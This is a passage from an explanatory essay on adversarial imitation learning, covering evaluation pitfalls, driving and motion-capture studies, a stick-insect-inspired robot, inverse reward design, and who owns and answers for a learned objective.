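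Wan and colleagues report better results than strong earlier methods on six robot tasks, particularly with few or noisy demonstrations. But the student policy still has only one peak, and the second signal can again push it towards the average of two good actions. When a driver has to choose a side, the teacher's action would be 2 metres to the left half the time and 2 metres to the right the other half. Aiming for the middle gives an average squared distance of 4, and aiming for one side gives 8, so this term pushes the student towards the box. The reward term, which uses AIRL's formula, pushes it towards one side. Whichever term has more influence, the student cannot reproduce both the left and right choices. Wan and colleagues accept this limit because the finished policy is fast, needing only a single pass through a small network.

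### When one behaviour is enough

Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the demonstrators' modes, and Chi and colleagues argued the same for small language models. This seems right for a car that has to get past a box. Both sides are safe, the car doesn't need to alternate between them, and a method trained to cover both modes may drive down the middle, into the box.

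Mode-seeking works well only if the surviving mode is a good one. Mode-seeking objectives favour common behaviour, which may be worse than rare behaviour. In the two-action world, the reverse divergence is 0.22 for always picking A and 1.61 for always picking B. If B were the careful way to drive, the learner would tend to drop it because fewer drivers chose it. If the two actions were equally common, the learner's starting weights can determine which one survives.

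Variety can also be part of doing the task well. In the music study, a fixed reward for harmony led to repetitive chords, and adding a discriminator made them more varied. The fixed reward did not penalise repetition, while the discriminator compared the output with a varied collection of songs. So although adversarial training loses some of the variety in the demonstrations, it may keep more than a hand-written or fixed reward would.

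The argument fails when the learner has to represent a population. Suppose engineers test a self-driving car in simulated traffic made up of imitated drivers. Of a hundred real drivers, about twenty might do B. A hundred copies of the collapsed policy all do A, so the car is never tested in the situation that B creates. Each copy may pass for a human driver when judged alone, so the engineers have to compare how often each behaviour occurs across many drives to detect the loss. They also have to decide beforehand which differences count as separate behaviours.

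## How closely do the trained systems match people?

Researchers commonly measure how closely a learner matches people in four ways, and a learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. A *task score* counts successes, such as drives that reach their destination without a crash. A *distributional measure* compares how often an event, such as hard braking, happens in the recordings and in the learner's runs. Researchers can also train a *fresh classifier*, a new discriminator that had no part in training the learner, and count how often it correctly distinguishes the learner from people. Or they can ask people to watch the runs and judge how humanlike they are.

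Suppose 80 per cent of drivers pass the box on the left and 20 per cent on the right, while the policy always passes on the left. Its task score is perfect, and a person who watches a single drive cannot notice the difference. The two distributions also look close, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.075 out of a possible 0.693. A newly trained classifier that receives one drive at a time can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, because it can only identify the right-hand drives as human. If it receives 20 drives at a time from the same source, it can be right 99 per cent of the time, because 20 human drives almost always include one on the right.

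The training discriminator's score is not independent evidence of how closely the policy matches people, because training changes the policy until that network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the human examples. Any difference the network misses stays in the policy. The network may also have memorised its examples, as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator did.

A new classifier avoids the first problem because the policy never trained against it. It avoids the second only if researchers test it on recordings kept out of its training. If it receives the same inputs as the old discriminator, it will also miss any differences those inputs don't show, so it should receive additional information, such as several seconds of history.

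### One imitated car on a highway

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used GAIL to train a driving policy on recordings of two Californian highways. The recordings, from the public NGSIM collection, track the traffic ten times a second for 45 minutes on each road. The policy drove one car at a time. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, except that they braked if they were about to hit the policy's car from behind.

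At each moment, the discriminator received the policy's acceleration and turn rate, along with 51 numbers describing the car's situation. Eight covered the car's speed, size and place in the lane. Another 40 gave the distance and relative speed of whatever surrounded it, and the last three showed whether it had collided, driven off the road or driven backwards.

Kuefler and colleagues simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each. For about the first two seconds, behavioural cloning predicted the recorded car's movements better than GAIL did. After that, cloning's errors built up, while GAIL's driving stayed stable. GAIL also collided less often than cloning and spent much less time off the road. Of the methods compared, GAIL had the lane-change rate closest to the drivers'.

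GAIL's driving was less human in its details. On straight stretches, it alternated between small left and right turns instead of holding the wheel still. It also almost never braked hard, which real drivers sometimes do. The discriminator probably could not detect the alternation, because it received one state and one action at a time, without the previous action, and each small turn is ordinary driving on its own.

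Some of GAIL's safety advantage may come from a reward for surviving rather than from imitation. A run ended when the car crashed, left the road or reversed, and the reward, −log(1 − D), was always positive, so each extra step added reward. Kuefler and colleagues did not test a constant reward in place of the discriminator's, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The simplest baseline shows that a system can do well on distributional measures and still drive badly. It drew every action from one fixed bell curve, whatever was happening on the road. It drove straight ahead and often crashed, yet it matched the recorded distributions very well for everything except jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

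Position error is usually the square root of the average squared distance between the imitator's car and the recorded one. Its weakness is different because, like any squared error, it favours the average. If half the drivers pass 2 metres to the left of the box's centre and half pass 2 metres to the right, a perfect imitator, which also passes on each side half the time, has an error of about 2.8 metres, while a car that drives straight into the box has an error of only 2 metres.

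### A highway full of imitated cars

Driving one simulated car among recorded ones is a fairly easy test of a learned policy, because the car's neighbours all behave like people. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) used the same policy to control up to 100 cars in a scene for 20 seconds. A policy trained while controlling only one car got rapidly worse as it controlled more. Errors compounded again, because a small error by one car put its neighbours into situations that the recordings did not contain, and their errors did the same to other cars.

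The remedy was to train the cars together, with one shared policy and one shared discriminator, adding ten cars every 200 rounds. This version stayed closer to the recorded positions, especially over longer periods, and had fewer collisions, hard stops and departures from the road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues considered giving the discriminator a memory, which might have helped detect faults such as the alternating steering. They kept one that scores each moment separately, because a discriminator with memory that gives a reward at every step can overfit and return large negative values at the start of a run, even when the driving closely resembles a real driver's.

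To reduce bad driving further, the same group added hand-written penalties to the discriminator's reward in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019). A car lost R points for a collision or for leaving the road, and half as many for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. Another version raised the penalty gradually as the car approached the edge of the road or the braking limit. The researchers tried values of R from 0 to 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the abrupt penalty and 1,000 for the gradual one.

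Training used the first 15 minutes of one highway's recordings, and testing used the remaining 30. Collisions, hard braking and time off the road all fell, as expected, since training penalized them. The number of lane changes, the gap to the car in front and the distribution of speeds also moved closer to the human data, which is more telling because no penalty covers them. The penalties probably kept cars out of situations where the discriminator's reward was of little use.

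But a penalty can also make a learner less like a human driver. Real drivers sometimes brake hard, so a penalty that eliminated hard braking would remove part of what the learner is supposed to copy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this in their theory, predicting that the learner cannot recover demonstrated behaviour that the designers have forbidden. They also predict that a shared policy will average the behaviour of drivers who differ.

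*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a test in which GAIL learned from simulated drivers of four types, from passive to aggressive. It kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average one. The simulated drivers followed hand-written rules, so the test is only indirect evidence about people, whose styles are less clear-cut.

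### Simulated traffic in 2025 and 2026

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, found a further reason why training many cars at once is unstable. Suppose a learner drives well while two other cars collide beside it. The discriminator scores the whole neighbourhood, and it gives this scene a low score because human recordings rarely contain such collisions. The learner then loses reward even though it drove well. With 10 neighbours, 10 pairs of cars include the learner and 45 do not. With 30 neighbours, the counts are 30 and 435, so interactions that don't involve the learner soon dominate the signal.

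They solve this by splitting the discriminator into two parts. One part scores how the car's movements fit the road. The other scores the car together with one neighbour at a time, and gives nearby cars more weight than distant ones. Neither part receives the relations between two other cars, so the discriminator may miss behaviour that involves three cars at once, such as braking because the second car ahead has braked. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it has no incentive to make its own driving realistic at the expense of theirs.

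Guo and colleagues started from a cloned policy and kept a cloning term in the objective throughout training. On a small sample of validation scenes, their method produced more realistic traffic than the undivided discriminator, with steadier scores. They also report the best result so far on the 2025 Sim Agents benchmark, a public competition run by the self-driving company Waymo. Both cloning and the discriminator shaped this policy, so the benchmark result does not show how much each contributed.

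The benchmark compares recorded movement with a distribution of simulations. According to *ECoSim* (2026), the program simulates up to 128 road users for 8 seconds and repeats each scene 32 times. For each of nine features, it then computes how likely the recorded movement was, given the spread of the 32 simulations. The features cover how vehicles move, how they interact and how well they keep to the road. A weighted average across the features gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

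SUMO, a traffic simulator that follows hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). On the 2025 version, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a score of 0.7852 for TrajTok, a learned model. Scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 version adds a term for running red lights. TrajTok scored 0.92 for keeping to the road and 0.81 for interactions, but only 0.49 for the details of movement.

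Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because the recording contains only one of the things a driver might have done. If drivers choose A 80 per cent of the time, a perfect simulator gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8 when the driver chose A and 0.2 when the driver did not. The model's score therefore does not mean it is half as good as a person. The score also treats each feature separately, so it can miss combinations of speed, distance and position that no driver would produce.

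This benchmark is losing its independence, as a discriminator does when a policy is trained against it. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the reward for fine-tuning simulated traffic. A policy trained this way may well become more realistic, but a high realism score is no longer good evidence that it has. Testing that would require a measure not used in training.

A June 2026 comparison shows the disagreement between measures unusually clearly, although none of its methods is adversarial. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars to reach a destination by driving among copies of themselves. The reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. One version added a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from a small amount of human driving. They compared both versions with SMART,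 a cloned model with some further training in simulation. The table gives results for one car among recorded human drivers. The score is the share of drives that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road. An at-fault collision is one that the tested car caused.

| Policy | Human driving data | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.654 | 1.6% |
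| Self-play alone | none | 0.967 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a cloned reference | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a cloned reference | 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% |

A car trained by self-play alone, without human driving data, achieved a task score of 0.967, so a high score is no evidence that a car drives like a person. This car scored much higher than SMART but caused more collisions with recorded people. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training left the score unchanged but cut these collisions by two thirds. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the self-play car as threading aggressively through narrow gaps, while the car also trained on human driving waits for people to pass. They also report that the human data made the driving more realistic on Waymo's measure. The recorded people could not react to the car, so the test can't establish how people would respond to it.

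The recordings limit all of these comparisons. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Waymo's dataset contains very few cyclists and little information about traffic signals. A simulator can therefore match the dataset closely and still poorly represent how people drive around cyclists.

### Body movement

A good match is harder to define for body movement. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated human body with 56 controllable joint angles. The demonstrations were motion-capture recordings of people. These recordings did not include the muscle forces that produced the movements, so the discriminator received no actions. The simulated body's proportions only roughly matched the people's, and some recordings showed limbs passing through the floor or feet floating above it.

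Merel and colleagues first gave the discriminator all the policy's inputs, including every joint angle and joint speed. The results were poor, and the arms especially jerked unnaturally. They suspect that small errors in the joint angles add up along the chain from torso to hand. They then limited the discriminator to the body's overall motion and balance and the positions of the head, hands and feet relative to the pelvis. They also stopped giving the policy measurements tied to a fixed point in the world. After these changes, training with less than 30 seconds of recorded walking produced movement that looked much more human.

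Some of this improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning may come from the starting poses rather than the discriminator. Merel and colleagues also trained the body without imitation, using only a reward for moving forwards. It learned an odd sideways skip when each run began in a random pose, and a still awkward but clearly more natural gait when runs began in poses taken from the recordings. The researchers also used recorded starting poses when they trained the body by imitation.

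The body also learned to get up from the floor, helped by a small hand-written reward for having its head at standing height. Some of the trained policies then repeatedly fell over and got up again. The recordings showed people getting up, so falling may have let the policies keep producing the demonstrated movements. In other tests, a single clip of about ten seconds was enough to teach a drunken walk or a walk like a chicken's, though not every clip worked.

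Merel and colleagues had no numerical measure of how closely their simulated bodies moved like people. They judged the movements themselves and published videos, and they say that the lack of a good objective function makes progress hard to assess. Neither they nor the highway studies trained a new classifier to tell the system's behavior from people's. This would be a demanding test for simulated characters, because a classifier could identify the human recordings by their flaws, such as feet that pass through the floor.

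### Weighing style against a task

A character that only imitates may walk convincingly but never go where a player or an operator wants. *AMP* (2021) introduced adversarial motion priors, in which a discriminator trained on motion clips judges the style of a movement and a hand-written reward sets the task. The policy is trained on the sum

total reward = w_task · task reward + w_style · style reward

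Take the earlier case of clips that show a calm walk and a task that requires a higher speed, here twice as fast, with weights that add up to 1. The character can walk as in the clips, or reach the required speed with a hurried shuffle. These are invented rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Style reward | Total with w_task = 0.3 | Total with w_task = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
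| Calm walk | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Hurried shuffle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two behaviours score equally at a task weight of 0.4. The character walks calmly and arrives late below this weight and shuffles above it, so a small change in the weights near this point can change the whole movement. Setting the style weight to zero leaves ordinary reinforcement learning and gaits like the sideways skip, while a character with no weight on the task can perform any movement from the clips, useful or not.

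The tie does not stay at 0.4, because the discriminator continues to learn. Once the character shuffles, the discriminator is trained to reject examples of it. If the style reward for the shuffle drops to 0.1, the shuffle's total at equal weights is 0.55 and the calm walk is better again. So the same weights can favour different behaviour early and late in training.

Adding clips of people running would ease the conflict, and *AMP* reports that training automatically selects suitable movements from a large collection. But the learner is then no longer trained to match the demonstrators' occupancy measure. If people run in 10 per cent of the clips and the task requires constant running, a character that does the task will run ten times as often as they do, even if each stretch of its movement looks human.

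*AMP* reports movement quality comparable to that of the best tracking methods, which use a hand-written formula to compare the character's pose with a recorded pose at every moment. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) makes a similar claim for its version of GAIL. These comparisons show more about visual quality and accuracy on known clips than about whether a character varies its movements as people do.

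In 2025, Ziyu Zhang, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues used a discriminator to train characters to track recorded motion. Their *adversarial differential discriminator* receives the difference between the character's state and the recorded one. Its only positive example is a difference of zero, and the differences the character produces are the negative examples. Designers no longer have to decide by hand how much an error in the knee angle matters compared with one in the position of the hand. However, the character must follow one particular recording from moment to moment, so the method measures how closely it matches that performance rather than a general style, as *AMP* does.

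A system can also combine parts of several people's movements. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) uses a separate discriminator for each group of body parts, so the legs might follow one set of recordings and the arms another. Each group can match its own recordings while the whole body moves in a way that no one recorded. There is then no human distribution to compare the complete movement with, so only human judgement can settle whether it looks natural.

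### Carrying out instructions

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) applied adversarial imitation to a task that involves language. Two players control virtual robots in a simulated playroom. The *setter* gives an instruction, such as to put an object on the bed, and the *solver* carries it out. Pairs of people provided the demonstrations, and training combined imitation of their recorded behaviour with a reward from a GAIL discriminator.

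In one episode, the discriminator's reward rose when the solver found the right object and again when it placed the object on the bed. The reward was also high at the beginning, before the solver had done anything, so a policy can evidently score well at moments when it shows no skill. The discriminator could not distinguish the solver from a person at that point because people waiting for an instruction stand around much as a program does.

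Human annotators watched recorded episodes and marked whether the solver or the setter had succeeded. They also marked episodes played by two people, whose success rate is the proper target for an imitator because people sometimes fail too. The annotators judged only success, so a solver could pass even if it took a route to the bed that no person would take. Matching the human success rate would therefore not establish that the program behaves like a person.

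*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a later paper from the same research programme, reports that the training loss and the probability a policy assigns to recorded human actions often correlate poorly with how well the policy does when people interact with it live. Live tests come closest to measuring what the researchers want to know, but they are slow and expensive, and each person tries different things. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) also used human judgements to compare its agent with people.

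*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) based its reward on human judgements instead of a discriminator. DeepMind first trained an agent by behavioural cloning and let people interact with it. Raters then watched the recordings and marked the moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. DeepMind trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train the agent further. Cloning was evidently good enough to start from, though this was not a controlled test of what a discriminator would have added. Unlike a discriminator's reward, this one was based on progress towards the goal rather than resemblance to a person.

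*The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robots that imitate a video demonstration, scores reaching the goal separately from imitating the demonstration. In simulation, a program checks whether the robot reached the goal. In both simulated and real scenes, people rate how well the robot imitated the demonstration, without being told how difficult the organisers consider the scene. They also choose between pairs of robots. A robot that puts a cup in the right place with an odd movement can therefore reach the goal but get a low rating for imitation.

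## Does the objective belong to the designers or to the demonstration data?

When engineers train a self-driving car by adversarial imitation, they don't write down its objective, and the drivers it learns to imitate don't choose it either. Whether the objective belongs to the designers or to the data depends on what "belong" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

*Dependence* concerns what changes the reward. If swapping the recordings changes the rewards, the objective depends on the recordings. *Authority* concerns who chose the objective and could have chosen otherwise. *Content* concerns what the objective is about, or what must be true of the learner's behaviour for it to succeed. With a speed limit, for example, a council has the authority to set it, the number may depend on accident records, and the content is how fast people drive.

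Dependence is the easiest of these to calculate. In the earlier two-action world, with an ideal discriminator and a policy that picks A and B equally often, we can change the recordings and the reward formula separately.

| Demonstrator's share of A | Formula | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −log(1 − D) | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| 80% | log D | −0.486 | −1.253 |
| 40% | −log(1 − D) | 0.588 | 0.788 |
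| 40% | log D | −0.811 | −0.606 |

Replacing the demonstrations can reverse which action earns more reward. The designers can also change the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. One such change keeps the order of the actions but makes every reward negative, so a learner that can end an episode early gains by doing so. The rewards also change with the learner's own behaviour, because the discriminator is trained on it.

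### A robot that learned from a stick insect

The argument for the data is that nobody specifies a reward, and the same program learns a new goal when someone gives it new recordings. A six-legged robot from 2026 is a good example because its demonstrator, a stick insect, did not know it was demonstrating anything. Researchers at Tohoku University in Japan and VISTEC, a research institute in Thailand, derived the robot's reward from the insect's walk. "We never told the robot how to walk," says Dai Owaki of Tohoku University in New Atlas' *Teaching a hexapedal robot to walk like a stick insect*. Instead, he says, the team asked "what the insect was trying to achieve".

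The team used AIRL so that it could reuse the learned reward. Tohoku University's *昆虫の「歩き方」を AI が解読しロボットへ* (2026), the press release on the project, explains that the discriminator consists of two networks. One estimates how good a movement is as walking, regardless of the body, and the other captures the effects specific to a particular body. A policy for a simulated stick insect learned a steady walk in which the hind legs stayed on the ground longest, as they do in real insects.

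The researchers then used RedMirror, a robot about 90 centimetres long with different proportions, joints and motors. It did not walk stably with the insect's policy. When they transferred only the reward network and trained a new policy with it, the robot learned a coordinated walk in about 70,000 steps of practice. With a simple conventional reward, training took about 200,000 steps, and the robot moved forward without coordinating its legs.

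Owaki's remark is accurate about the gait, since nobody specified which leg should move when. But the team did specify a good deal:

- the recording, a single stretch of straight walking on flat ground from an open dataset, with three or four cycles of steps;
- the learning method and the division of the discriminator into two networks;
- the policy's inputs, which were the body's posture, the angles of 18 joints and which feet touched the ground, and its outputs, which were commands to those joints;
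- the reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO);
- the simulated body;
- a correction that matches the average and spread of the real robot's motion-sensor readings to those in simulation.

Any run of AIRL also needs a discount factor and a rule for when a run ends.

The insect had no authority over the objective, since it neither chose to be a model for robots nor could have refused. How far the objective depended on the insect is harder to judge. A direct test would replace the recording with another animal's walk and keep everything else fixed. The recording contains no rough ground and no injured insect, yet on uneven ground the timing of the simulated legs shifted to a wave running from front to back. When the researchers disabled the right middle leg, the front and hind legs compensated by spending more of each cycle on the ground. Tohoku University points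 out that this resembles how living creatures walk over rough ground. The recording may have contained the basis of this behaviour, but the details must also have come from the simulated physics and from how the networks generalise.

The demonstration data's strongest claim to the objective is that they supplied its content. The reward worked on a body where the policy failed, so it must have captured something about walking beyond one insect's joint angles. It is much less certain that this is what the insect was trying to achieve. AIRL's guarantee does not cover environments with randomness, and Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* that performance suffers in them. Three or four cycles of steps are also too little data to distinguish a goal from a habit.

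The comparison with the simple reward also slightly overstates the insect's contribution, because designers can write a reward for coordination by hand. *Seamless multi-skill learning* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that did not learn skills accurately from the imitation reward alone and tended to hop. Its designers wanted it to alternate its legs like a real animal, so they wrote an additional reward that specified the animal's gait as patterns of true and false values.

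Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, trained a discriminator on optimised movements they had generated by computer rather than on animal data. The resulting policy had natural-looking gaits and let a real six-legged robot cross complex terrain without vision. The designers made the demonstrations themselves, so any objective taken from the data also comes from them.

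### The written reward as evidence

The main reason to say the objective belongs to the designers is that they decide how it is produced. They choose whom to record, what the discriminator receives and how its output becomes a reward, and they could have made each choice differently. The resulting objective may still not be the one they wanted, since even people who write a reward by hand often get one they didn't intend.

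*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the designer's intent and not as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a program to recognise these kinds of terrain and bases the reward on its output. When the robot comes to lava, which she never thought of, the program returns a meaningless classification, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

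The remedy depends on where Alice tested her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces there)

The number β represents how good a designer Alice is. The robot works backwards from the reward she wrote to the rewards she may have meant. Her test environment had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava fits what she wrote as well as one that ignores lava.

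Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the route through the lava takes 4 steps, and the detour takes 7. The robot considers three equally likely true rewards, in which crossing the lava has no further effect on the score, subtracts 100 points, or adds 100 points.

| Route | Lava is neutral | Lava costs 100 | Lava earns 100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | −104 | 96 | −4 | −104 |
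| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still drives into the lava. One that plans for the worst case takes the detour, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot do roughly this. In small grid worlds, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when no sensor was designed to detect lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's output for each square. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot, and the cautious one had to infer the true reward from terrain that was already classified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava.

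Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and inverse reward design infers one from a written reward, but the two methods are closely related. In one approximation of inverse reward design, the written reward serves as a compact way of demonstrating, because the robot works out how it would behave under that reward in the test environment and then treats this behaviour as if it were β demonstrations by Alice.

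The choice of demonstrations can also be treated as evidence of what the designers intend. Engineers who select recordings of careful drivers on dry roads give good evidence of what they want on dry roads and very little of what they want on ice. GAIL still trains the policy on the discriminator's output on ice, as though the engineers had intended that reward. PAGAR keeps every reward that fits the demonstrations well enough, which comes closer to the caution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend.

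This strengthens the designers' claim to the *intended* objective, which remains theirs even if they never write it down, but weakens their claim to the content of the actual objective. Alice, for example, had full authority over her robot's reward but did not know what it contained.

### Shared, or nobody's?

The objective depends on both the designers and the data, but their contributions cannot be divided into shares. In the table of four rewards, the recordings determine which action is better, the formula determines whether acting is worth anything at all, and neither produces a reward without the other. Calling this joint ownership would be misleading, because it suggests that the people recorded had some authority over the result, when a driver filmed from above a motorway did not help decide anything about the car that later imitated her.

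A more radical view is that the reward at any moment belongs to neither the designers nor the demonstration data. Training produced it, nobody chose its value for any particular state, and usually nobody has inspected it. The two-action world partly supports this view, because the frozen discriminator there rewards a policy for always picking A, which the demonstrator did not do and the designers did not want.

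*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical study of when rewards can express goals, separates the case where the learner holds the preferences from the case where a designer holds them and judges the learner by her own observations. In the second case, a reward expresses the designer's goal only if it ranks policies as she does over the long run. Suppose she wants the learner to match the demonstrator's 80 per cent. At the ideal end of GAIL's training, both actions have a reward of 0.693, so a policy that always picks A, one that always picks B and one that matches the demonstrator all earn the same, even though the designer does not rank them equally.

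Yet training has succeeded at that point. Her goal therefore lies in the whole game, in which the discriminator would respond to any change in the policy, and no single reward along the way expresses it. The divergence that the game reduces does rank the matching policy first. It makes more sense to ask who owns this standing objective, "match these recordings, as far as this discriminator can tell", than to ask who owns the reward at step 40,000. The designers have the authority over it. The demonstrators' behaviour supplies much of its content, and it depends on both. (AIRL is a partial exception, since its designers mean to keep the learned reward and use it again.)

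The method also allows designers to inspect the learned reward, though in practice they may not. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Infer and Adapt*, learned reward functions from demonstrations of two-legged walking and then analysed them to identify the demonstrator's strategy. The Klask researchers also probed their discriminator. Such checks can miss bad behaviour in states nobody thought to test, but skipping them when they are possible is still a decision by the team.

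### From human-defined objectives to human behaviour

Some people conclude from the role of designers that AI systems must be a reflection of humanity. The argument runs like this:

1. Humans define an AI system's objective.
2. The system learns whatever serves that objective.
3. Therefore, what it learns reflects human behaviour.

The first two steps are about authority and dependence, while the conclusion is about content. The conclusion follows only if the objective is also *about* human behaviour, and often it isn't. People wrote the rule that checkmate wins a game of chess, but the rule refers only to the positions of pieces, and a program can satisfy it with moves that no person has ever played. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules and self-play, without any human games. Similarly, people wrote the reward for the self-play car of Cornelisse and colleagues, but the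 car learned to drive without any human recordings.

A defender of the argument could reply that the objective still reflects what people *want*. The chess rule exists because people enjoy the game, and the penalty for crashing exists because people would rather not be hit. That is fair, but it is a different conclusion, because what people want often differs from how they behave, as recordings of motorway traffic show. Inverse Reward Design adds that a written reward is only evidence of what people want, so even that link is loose.

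Because a discriminator is meant to measure resemblance to the demonstrator, it can supply the missing premise, but only if the recordings are of people. The recordings in Ho and Ermon's experiments and those behind RedMirror were not of people. Chi and colleagues' student models imitated GPT-5-Chat, which was trained partly on human writing, so any human content reached them indirectly, after a good deal of further training by OpenAI.

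Human recordings are not enough either, because the objective omits whatever the discriminator cannot detect, such as a box whose location it is never given. The policy must also cover the range of what people do, and a driving policy that always passes on the left does not. If all these conditions are met, the conclusion holds for the policy's final behaviour but not for how it learned, since no person learned to walk by trying 75 million state-action pairs scored by a classifier.

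The conclusion is therefore a matter of degree and must be established separately for each system. The fact that a human defined the objective is not evidence for that conclusion.

### Behaviour that nobody wanted

Suppose the car whose discriminator had poor information drives into the box and injures someone. Who is responsible, given that no driver in the recordings did this and no engineer wanted it?

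Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that perhaps nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for its behaviour. But if the machine learns, they can in principle no longer predict that behaviour, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they could not foresee. In Matthias's view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The machine can hardly be held responsible instead, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.

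In adversarial imitation, the designers write neither the reward nor the behaviour, and the reward changes in every round. They may therefore be unable to predict a particular action, but it does not follow that they could not foresee that kind of harm. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, and we still blame them. Similarly, an engineer who leaves obstacles out of the discriminator's inputs cannot predict which box the car will hit, but could have predicted that it would hit some.

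What a designer can be expected to foresee also depends on published research. In 2016, a designer might reasonably have been surprised when a learner went in circles to collect a positive reward. Kostrikov and colleagues explained the problem in 2018, so a designer who runs into it now has overlooked a known fault and could be negligent. New kinds of failure will still occur, and designers cannot be expected to foresee those until research has explained them.

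Several parties may also share the responsibility. A software library's developer may have chosen the reward formula, one team may have recorded the drivers, and another may have decided that the car was ready for the road. Some philosophers think the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible, since each can blame the others.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's problem into four gaps: *culpability*, or who deserves blame; *moral accountability*, or who can explain and justify what happened; *public accountability*, or who owes the public an explanation; and *active responsibility*, or who has to prevent such harm beforehand. For the car and the box, these questions have different answers. Perhaps no single engineer deserves much blame, but the designers can still be obliged to find out what the discriminator had learned and say so, and a public authority that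 approved the car can be obliged to explain why. The duty to prevent harm falls most clearly on whoever has authority over the objective, because they are the ones who can change it.

The recorded drivers have no such authority. The reward depends on what they did, but that alone does not make them responsible for it. Most of them neither knew nor agreed that their driving would be used this way, and they had no control over the discriminator's inputs. A demonstrator who deliberately recorded dangerous driving to spoil the system would be a different case.

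### Credit for a portrait

People also divide credit for what such systems produce. In a famous case from 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of an imaginary man, for 432,500 dollars. Obvious, a group of three Frenchmen, had made it with a GAN trained on thousands of historical portraits, drawing on code by Robbie Barrat, a young programmer and artist. They signed the picture with the formula for the objective in Goodfellow and colleagues' game.

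In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues used the sale to study how people allocate credit and responsibility for art of this kind. How participants allocated both depended on how humanlike they thought the AI system was. The researchers could also shift these judgements by describing the system as a tool to some participants and as an agent to others.

This is useful evidence about credit but poor evidence about whose objective it was. Calling a GAN an artist may change how much praise its makers receive, but it doesn't change which recordings or formula the discriminator's output depends on, or who chose them. Credit also covers work that has no bearing on the objective. After training ended, someone had to pick one picture out of many, print it, frame it and persuade an auction house to sell it. The long-dead painters whose work the GAN was trained on supplied most of the objective's content,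 but their names are not on the picture.
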